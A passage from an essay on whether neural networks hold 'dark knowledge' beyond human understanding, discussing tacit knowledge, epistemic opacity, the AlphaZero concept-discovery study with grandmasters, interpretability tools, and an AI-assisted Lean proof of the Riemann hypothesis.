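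Shevchenko thinks Polanyi's idea already covers the case. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess by playing itself, starting with only the rules. It gave up pieces early for advantages that were far from obvious, in a style chess players would call intuition. Shevchenko describes what it learned as opaque tacit knowledge, or an artificial analogue of it. People could in theory extract a set of rules from Deep Blue, but they can learn from AlphaZero only by imitation, as they would from a human master. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik stressed this point when he analysed its games.

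If players can pick up AlphaZero's knowledge by imitation, they can come to sense it, which makes it tacit by Wang's own tests. Thalmann would resist calling it tacit. In the thesis, Thalmann grants networks a "thin" know-how, meaning reliable success at the tasks they trained on, but holds that opacity alone does not make knowledge tacit. The argument relies on the philosophers Gascoigne and Thornton, who distinguish codifying a skill in general rules from articulating it by demonstration and correction. Tacit knowledge can't be codified in general rules, but a master can still articulate it to a suitable pupil. AlphaZero can do part of what a master does by showing a pupil a better move, but it cannot point to the feature of the position that the pupil overlooked.

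Wang would do best to concede that whatever players absorb is tacit, and to claim only the rest as dark knowledge. A player who has acquired a taste for early sacrifices, for example, does not yet know which ones will work. This makes dark knowledge a smaller category that is hard to measure, since nobody can tell in advance how much players will eventually absorb.

The computer scientist Peter Denning is far less willing than Shevchenko to compare machines with people. In *Turing's Mistake* (2027), he denies that machines can acquire human tacit knowledge. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, outlines his argument that computers can work only with what has a physical encoding. Tacit knowledge resists encoding, so he concludes that computers cannot acquire common sense, skilled performance or culture. Denning points to Cyc, a project begun in the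 1980s to write common sense down, which had 25 million entries after forty years and still fell short.

Cyc is good evidence that people cannot write down all their common sense, but much weaker evidence that a network cannot learn some of it from examples. Go professionals never wrote down their feel for a weak group, but AlphaGo learned a great deal from their moves. Denning is more persuasive when he says that a robot cannot grasp how a violinist feels while playing, though that leaves open whether the robot could learn to play.

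Denning also holds that networks form tacit knowledge of their own: "Machines cannot read our tacit knowledge and we cannot read theirs." The second half of that sentence describes what Wang calls dark knowledge. The first half is less helpful to Wang because it makes the barrier symmetrical. If Denning is right, a violinist's skill is as dark to a machine as AlphaGo's is to a violinist. Wang can accept this, since his tests are about people, but the case for a separate name then depends on how hard the barrier is to cross. Denning calls it "uncrossable", but whether he is right is not a matter of definition.

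## Is dark knowledge really beyond human understanding?

Denning's "uncrossable" implies that nobody will ever be able to read what a network has learned. Wang's definition can be read more modestly, since people may be unable to state AlphaGo's knowledge only because nobody has worked it out yet. Philosophers of computer simulation have terms for this difference.

### Opaque now, or opaque for good?

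*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the two definitions that are usually the starting point. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that matters to justifying its result. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of this.

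A spreadsheet is opaque to a new user until they read the formulas. A weather simulation that performs a trillion calculations is essentially opaque to everyone, because nobody could follow every step in an eighty-year life, which has only about two and a half billion seconds. But meteorologists understand a good deal about the simulation because they wrote its equations and know what it is calculating.

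The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes between not knowing how a network works and not knowing what it has learned. Wang's dark knowledge needs the second kind of ignorance, because the first is too common to mark out a special kind of knowledge and isn't confined to machines. According to an essay on Crooked Timber (2026), people have no access to many of their own brain processes, though they can track what goes in and what comes out. The essay also describes how writers long used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms whose beginning and end they could see but whose workings they could not.

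So Wang's definition requires only ordinary opacity about what a network has learned, but the claim that dark knowledge lies beyond human understanding requires essential opacity, which AlphaGo's good play can't establish. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which also leaves room for cases between the two. Alvarado (2021) gives the pessimists some support in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* by arguing that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from people's limitations. If so, more skill or patience would presumably not remove it.

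David Weinberger, who writes about technology and knowledge, made a claim similar to Wang's in a 2017 essay, *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand*. He argues that machine learning separates knowledge from understanding, so that people can have well-founded answers without understanding why they are right. His argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can sense the knowledge, so it avoids the problem Wang has with that test. But the "never" in the title is an extra claim, since people could have such answers for ten years and then come to understand them.

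### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Chess offers a way to test the claim that people can never understand dark knowledge, because AlphaZero learned the game without human examples and plays it better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in the program that people lacked and teach them to grandmasters. They were looking for "machine-unique knowledge", their term for knowledge that machines have and people don't, and they give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example.

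AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position, suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. For each position, every unit in the network produces a number called its activation. These activations change with the position, even though the weights are fixed after training, so they record how the network represents each position.

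The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among these activations. In practice that means a list of numbers, $v$, with one number for each unit in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its number in $v$ and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find $v$ without knowing in advance what the concept was, they compared a line of play that the search preferred with one it had judged worse:

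$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

$z_t^{+}$ stands for the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ for those at the same point in the worse line. $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$. Keeping it small pushes most of the entries to zero, so the concept depends on few units. If the better line works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

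Suppose a layer has only two units, and their activations after one move are (5, 3) in the preferred line and (3, 2) in the worse one. After two moves they are (4, 2.5) and (3, 3). The vector (1, 0), which uses only the first unit, scores the preferred line higher after each move, by 5 to 3 and then 4 to 3. The vector (0, 1) fails because it scores the preferred line lower after two moves, by 2.5 to 3. A vector of zeros also satisfies the inequalities as printed, so a working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum gap. The main layer in the study had 16,384 units, which leaves many possible vectors. The researchers narrowed the choice by adding worse lines that branched off at later moves.

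### Keeping what was new and teachable

Many vectors found this way capture something players already know, or a quirk of a single position. The researchers therefore looked only at positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. With that difference in rating, the stronger version should score about 61 per cent of the points in a match between them.

They then tested whether each concept could help another network. They chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

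To test for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through AlphaZero's network. In the main layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, and those from human games spanned 7,857. A concept counted as novel if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could rebuild its vector more accurately than the patterns from human games, however many patterns the researchers used. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every thousand candidates passed both filters.

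The novelty test is the weaker of the two. A 5 per cent difference in dimensions is only a rough guide to a difference in ideas. The test also ran both sets of games through a network trained on games like AlphaZero's, so a human idea that the network represents poorly would not show up in the human total.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) names the pupils as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

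The table gives the published scores, with changes and totals worked out from them.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper prints a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would fit 7 of 16.)

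In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero sent the bishop two squares further, to provoke Black into chasing it with a pawn, and then pulled it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but the same sacrifice loses without that pawn move. The grandmaster was surprised to see the old idea of provoking a weakness used to prepare a slow queen sacrifice. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

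The teaching did not work for another concept, which involved playing for space while a pawn behind, with less concern than usual for the king's safety. The preprint describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching but missed its move in a different puzzle afterwards. In the second puzzle, the grandmaster rejected a pawn advance because the opponent could reply with a rook move. According to AlphaZero's calculations, that reply put the rook on a bad square.

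### What so small a test can show

Four people are too few to show how well grandmasters in general learn from AlphaZero. But one clear counterexample would disprove the claim that nobody can learn any of AlphaZero's machine-unique knowledge, so the number of players matters less than whether their improvement was real.

Players improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about one time in eighteen, so the result is encouraging but not decisive. Schut and colleagues report a much firmer result, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. With these counts, an ordinary standard error across thirteen concepts can't be lower than about 0.3, so they must have calculated theirs another way.

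A more serious weakness is that the grandmasters had no comparison group, unlike the student networks, which improved less when trained on random positions. Perhaps grandmasters who had studied random AlphaZero positions would have improved just as much, simply by learning to look for stranger moves. The researchers raise this possibility but doubt it explains much, because top players already look for unobvious ideas. The scores also somewhat understated what the grandmasters had learned, because in the final round players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, which earned them nothing.

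The preprint concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The published version more cautiously calls the study a "proof of concept". That caution is right, partly because of the sample and partly because the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples. The grandmasters never saw concepts that couldn't be taught this way. The study is fair evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but it can't show how much.

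The grandmasters learned from examples, as apprentices do, and the teaching did not put that knowledge into words. The researchers warn that their own descriptions of the concepts may miss part of them. In Wang's terms, what the players gained went from dark to tacit, and the part that people can express is still small.

### Reading a network's activity

Interpretability researchers try to put dark knowledge into words. One common tool is a probe, a simple formula that predicts a known feature from a network's activations. To test for knowledge of bishops, a researcher records the activations for chess positions with and without a bishop, fits the formula to them and tries it on new positions. If the formula predicts correctly, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read.

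In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many human concepts this way, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues also checked their method on familiar ideas before looking for new ones. On positions held back for testing, their vectors gave the right ordering 99 per cent of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 92 per cent for a set of strategic themes, but only 76 per cent for features taken from the chess engine Stockfish.

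A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information it finds. The researchers tested for use by pushing AlphaZero's activations in the direction of a strategic theme, and it then solved more puzzles on that theme. This is good evidence that this direction affects play. But probes need labelled examples, so they can only find ideas that somebody already has, which makes them a poor way to look for dark knowledge.

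A more ambitious programme, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out the calculation inside the network. It remains unfinished, as the title of a survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggests. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the company's team is turning to safety work that should produce results sooner. Neel Nanda described a similar change in his team's work in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

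Lindsey is more hopeful about translating a model's internal activity into text. In December 2025 Anthropic presented Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. By May 2026 Anthropic had also published work on "natural language autoencoders". An autoencoder turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from it. Here, as the name implies, the code is text. If the activity can be rebuilt from the text, the text must carry much of the information, although a person may still take it to mean something else.

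These developments may reduce only one of the two kinds of ignorance that Boge distinguishes. People may get better at finding out what a model represents while remaining unable to explain how it works. That weakens a strong version of Wang's claim, which concerns the machine's knowledge. But the translations can be wrong, and Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

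They may also work least well where Wang's case is strongest. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because words already carry ideas with them. A new concept might need a new word. A translator limited to existing words could describe AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre as "provoking a weakness" and leave out whatever made it new.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

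With the Riemann hypothesis, people have all the symbols but still lack the understanding. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, and so limits how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof came without a paper and consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

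The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written programs had checked the steps.

The length of a version in ordinary mathematical prose is less certain. Alpöge first put it at more than 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000. A mathematician reading ten pages a day would need more than sixteen years to finish.

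The proof is explicit knowledge by Wang's definition, because it is written entirely in symbols. It is also opaque in Humphreys's sense to every mathematician alive. So Wang's distinction between explicit and dark knowledge doesn't match the distinction between what people understand and what they don't. The proof is still easier to understand than AlphaGo's weights, because someone who knows Lean can pick any step and see why it follows from earlier ones, whereas a single weight contains no reason for anything. The difficulty is seeing how the proof's millions of small steps add up to an idea.

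Mathematicians treat that as a real gap. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute is withholding its $1 million prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. The prize rules thus separate knowledge from understanding, as Weinberger does. A proof that people can read may also be wrong. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo appeared on the same day as Alpöge's, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

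The length of the Lean code is weak evidence that the ideas in it are beyond people. Nature's *Anthropic AI 'formalizes' proof of Fermat's last theorem in just 11 days* (September 2026) reported that Claude had produced a 13-million-line proof of a theorem that mathematicians had proved and understood decades earlier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres summarises, expects that distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof will take years. Much of the code may be padding, since Alpöge has admitted to making it long for fun and bets that most of it is unnecessary.
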